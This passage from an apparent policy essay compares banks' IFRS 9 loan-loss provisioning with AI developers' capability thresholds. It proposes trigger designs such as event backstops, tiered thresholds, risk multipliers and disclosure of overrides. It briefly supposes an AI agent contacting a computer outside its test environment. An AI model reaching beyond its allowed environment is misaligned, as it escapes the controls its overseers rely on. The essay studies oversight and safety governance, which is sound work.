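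We cannot tell from any of these cases how much was due to pressure and how much to honest uncertainty. Behn and Couaillier could separate the two better because the euro area's credit register records how different banks assess the same borrower. To do the same for AI, a developer and an independent team would each have to estimate the probability that the same model had crossed the same threshold, and record it before anyone decided how to respond. Researchers could then check whether the gap between the two estimates varies with the pressure on the developer, which they could measure by the cost of the required safeguards or the size of the developer's lead.

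Suppose the independent teams put the probability at 30% on average, developers that would only have to add cheap safeguards put it at 28%, and developers that would have to pause put it at 12%. This would be good evidence that pressure affects the estimates developers declare, especially if the same developer gave lower estimates for thresholds that would cost it more to cross.

Collecting enough data would take years. If five developers each released four major models a year and tested each model against three thresholds, there would be 60 comparisons a year. These comparisons would not be independent, because a company's successive models and tests have a lot in common. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a start, but Anthropic has redacted much of the evidence.

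Even without these data, the banking finding most likely to carry over is that firms use their discretion over estimates to their own advantage. This requires only that a firm makes the estimate itself and is worse off if the estimate is high. Both conditions hold for AI developers, and a pause could cost them far more, relative to their size, than a larger provision costs most banks.

### Stages for loans and tiers for models

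*The Calculus of Expected Loss* predicted that the boundary between stages 1 and 2 would become the most significant cliff in IFRS 9. In the euro area, the jump in provisions at that boundary turned out to be fairly small, and banks still make most of their provisions at default. The jump is dangerous to a bank only when many loans cross the boundary together. For the small bank in the earlier examples, moving one of its 1,000 loans to stage 2 costs $10,942, about half a percent of its $2 million headroom.

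An AI developer is more like a bank with a single loan than one with many. When its best model crosses a threshold, the new requirements apply to its most important product all at once. Safeguards are also harder to adjust by small amounts than provisions are. A bank can set aside 1% more for a loan, but securing half of a data centre does little good because thieves will attack the other half.

AI thresholds therefore probably have steeper cliffs, and a company may respond to a steep cliff by changing the rule. Anthropic accepted the requirements of May 2025, which it could manage, and dropped the later ones, which might have meant years of delay. OpenAI accepted the requirements for Astra after the break-in had forced it to introduce some of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI is also rewriting its framework now that its models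 are reaching the critical thresholds, though not necessarily to weaken it.

Banks can't rewrite IFRS 9 when a recession begins, although in 2020 they obtained relief from some of its consequences. A company can rewrite its own voluntary AI policy, so a sharp increase in requirements at a threshold threatens that policy more than it would an accounting standard.

### How a safeguard differs from a provision

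AI has nothing like banks' records of past loans, so triggers based on risk models are less reliable in AI than in banking. This strengthens the case for triggers based on observable abilities or events. Banks' advantage is limited, though, because past data help only if people keep behaving the same way. Behn and Couaillier cite a 2015 study by Rajan and colleagues, which found that banks' default models failed because they did not account for how the growing practice of selling loans to investors had changed behaviour. An AI risk model could fail in the same way if attackers adapt to safeguards.

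Unlike a loan-loss provision, which absorbs a loss, an AI safeguard can prevent one. If a developer adds a safeguard a year late, people may suffer harm that it would have prevented. This favours earlier triggers for AI than for loans. But false alarms can also do more damage in AI, because a developer cannot recover the months it lost to an unnecessary pause, whereas a bank that provisions too much can later add the excess back to its profits.

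A bank's owners are the first to bear its losses, but much of the harm from AI would fall on people with no connection to the developer. The developer therefore has less reason than a bank to look for bad news, so the banking evidence probably understates the problem of discretion in AI. Some of the harm may also be irreversible, which is another argument for acting early.

Auditors and supervisors check banks' estimates, yet many banks have provisioned too little. AI developers face less outside scrutiny, so their errors may well be larger. But a higher provision automatically reduces a bank's profit, while crossing some AI thresholds currently has mild consequences, so developers have less reason to understate their risk estimates. A law that made the consequences severe without adding outside checks would probably make those estimates less accurate.

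### Turning banking's remedies into trigger designs

The easiest remedy to copy is the observed-event backstop, which would require a developer to act after any event on a list, regardless of its risk model's estimate. For example, if an agent contacted a computer outside its test environment, the test would stop until someone from another team had shown that the contact was harmless. If this rule interrupted 40 harmless tests a month for half a day each, and a day's delay cost $50,000, the false alarms would cost $1 million a month, which a leading developer could afford. The listed events must be ones that software can detect, because staff who first have to decide whether an event is serious may let it pass, as OpenAI's staff did in June. A backstop can't help if the first visible event is the disaster, as could happen if someone quietly used a model's advice to build a weapon.

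Adding safeguards in smaller steps would reduce a developer's incentive to report a result just below a threshold. Koessler and colleagues describe a system, used in many industries, with two risk limits. Above the higher limit, a risk is unacceptable. Between the two, a company must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI regulator could replace one threshold that requires $100 million of safeguards with four that require $25 million each. A developer whose model had just reached a threshold would then save $25 million, rather than $100 million, by reporting a slightly lower result. The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues supported several tiers of capability thresholds (0.90 on a scale from −2 to 2), and Anthropic writes in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds for AI research, with milder requirements.

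Developers can expand monitoring and restrict access step by step, but security against theft is harder to add gradually. *Methodological thoughts on expected loss estimates for IFRS 9 impairment* (2014) proposed eliminating sudden jumps in loan-loss allowances by measuring credit risk continuously. AI risk estimates are too imprecise for this, because nobody could tell whether a small change in the estimate reflected a change in the risk.

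An AI regulator couldn't set parameters from past losses the way Spain's central bank did, but it could set a margin for uncertainty, as bank supervisors already can. Accountancy Europe's *Financial instruments reporting supervisory expectations versus financial reporting requirements* (2025) lists premiums added to credit-risk estimates when a bank's model or data are inadequate, as well as minimum provisions for bad loans.

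Suppose a developer estimates a 0.1% monthly risk of the $10 billion cyberattack. The regulator multiplies the estimate by five, to 0.5%, if only the developer has tested the model, and by two, to 0.2%, if outsiders have tested it as well. Since the break-even level was 0.4%, the developer has to add the safeguards unless it lets outsiders test the model. These multipliers reward better evidence, but the developer could still start from a lower estimate. To make that harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a biological weapon and releasing it.

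Someone would still have to choose the multipliers and the acceptable level of risk. Other industries offer little guidance, because the acceptable annual probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country. The choice is therefore largely political. The experts in the survey strongly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43), mildly opposed leaving it to governments alone (−0.42), and favoured panels that include both (1.08).

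OpenAI has proposed a shared measure that would avoid some of these judgements. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, companies would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold. Outsiders could probably check perplexity more easily than a risk estimate, but it measures general ability rather than danger.

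Companies will sometimes have good reasons to override a trigger. They could publish the test result, the requirement they are setting aside, the reason and an end date, much as bank regulators did with capital relief in 2020. Anthropic already records changes to its policy and promises to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, though generally in its next Risk Report, which may be months away. A law could require notice within days and let the company send confidential details only to the regulator.

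Disclosing overrides would cost little, though companies may resist it. In the survey, private-sector respondents were much less supportive than others of requiring companies to tell an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (0.50 against 1.33). Disclosure doesn't stop a company from overriding its rules, since it can announce a change openly and still make it, as Anthropic did. But it would let outsiders see whether overrides become more common when companies are under pressure.

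Building safeguards before they are needed could bring the greatest benefit of the remedies but is the hardest to introduce. Chen and Huang suggest countercyclical buffers as one way to keep expected-loss rules from deepening a crisis, and Abad and colleagues note that several countries now make banks build such buffers in normal times. A developer's equivalent would be secure computing systems, tested monitors and trained staff, all ready before a model reaches the threshold. Unlike a bank's buffer, which regulators release in a crisis, these safeguards would stay in place and let the developer continue its work. If OpenAI had prepared enough secure systems before August, fewer Astra projects would have had to stop.

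Suppose a safeguard takes nine months to build, but the developer sees the threshold coming only four months ahead. It must then pause for five months or proceed without protection. If a rule makes every developer start work a year before the earliest date the threshold could plausibly be reached, the safeguard is ready in time, even if the developer's own forecast is wrong. Some of the work will be wasted because the threshold comes later than expected or the threat turns out to be different. The rule also can't produce safeguards that nobody knows how to build, such as reliable protection against the most capable state hackers.

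A company that prepares early also pays for it before its competitors do, while the public gets much of the benefit. A shared rule, such as devoting a fixed share of computing power to the next set of safeguards, would burden the most careful companies less. It would probably slow every company it covers a little in quiet periods, much as bank buffers reduced average lending in simulations. The rule would also have to cover foreign developers, or the companies it covered would have the same complaint about competition that led Anthropic to change its policy.
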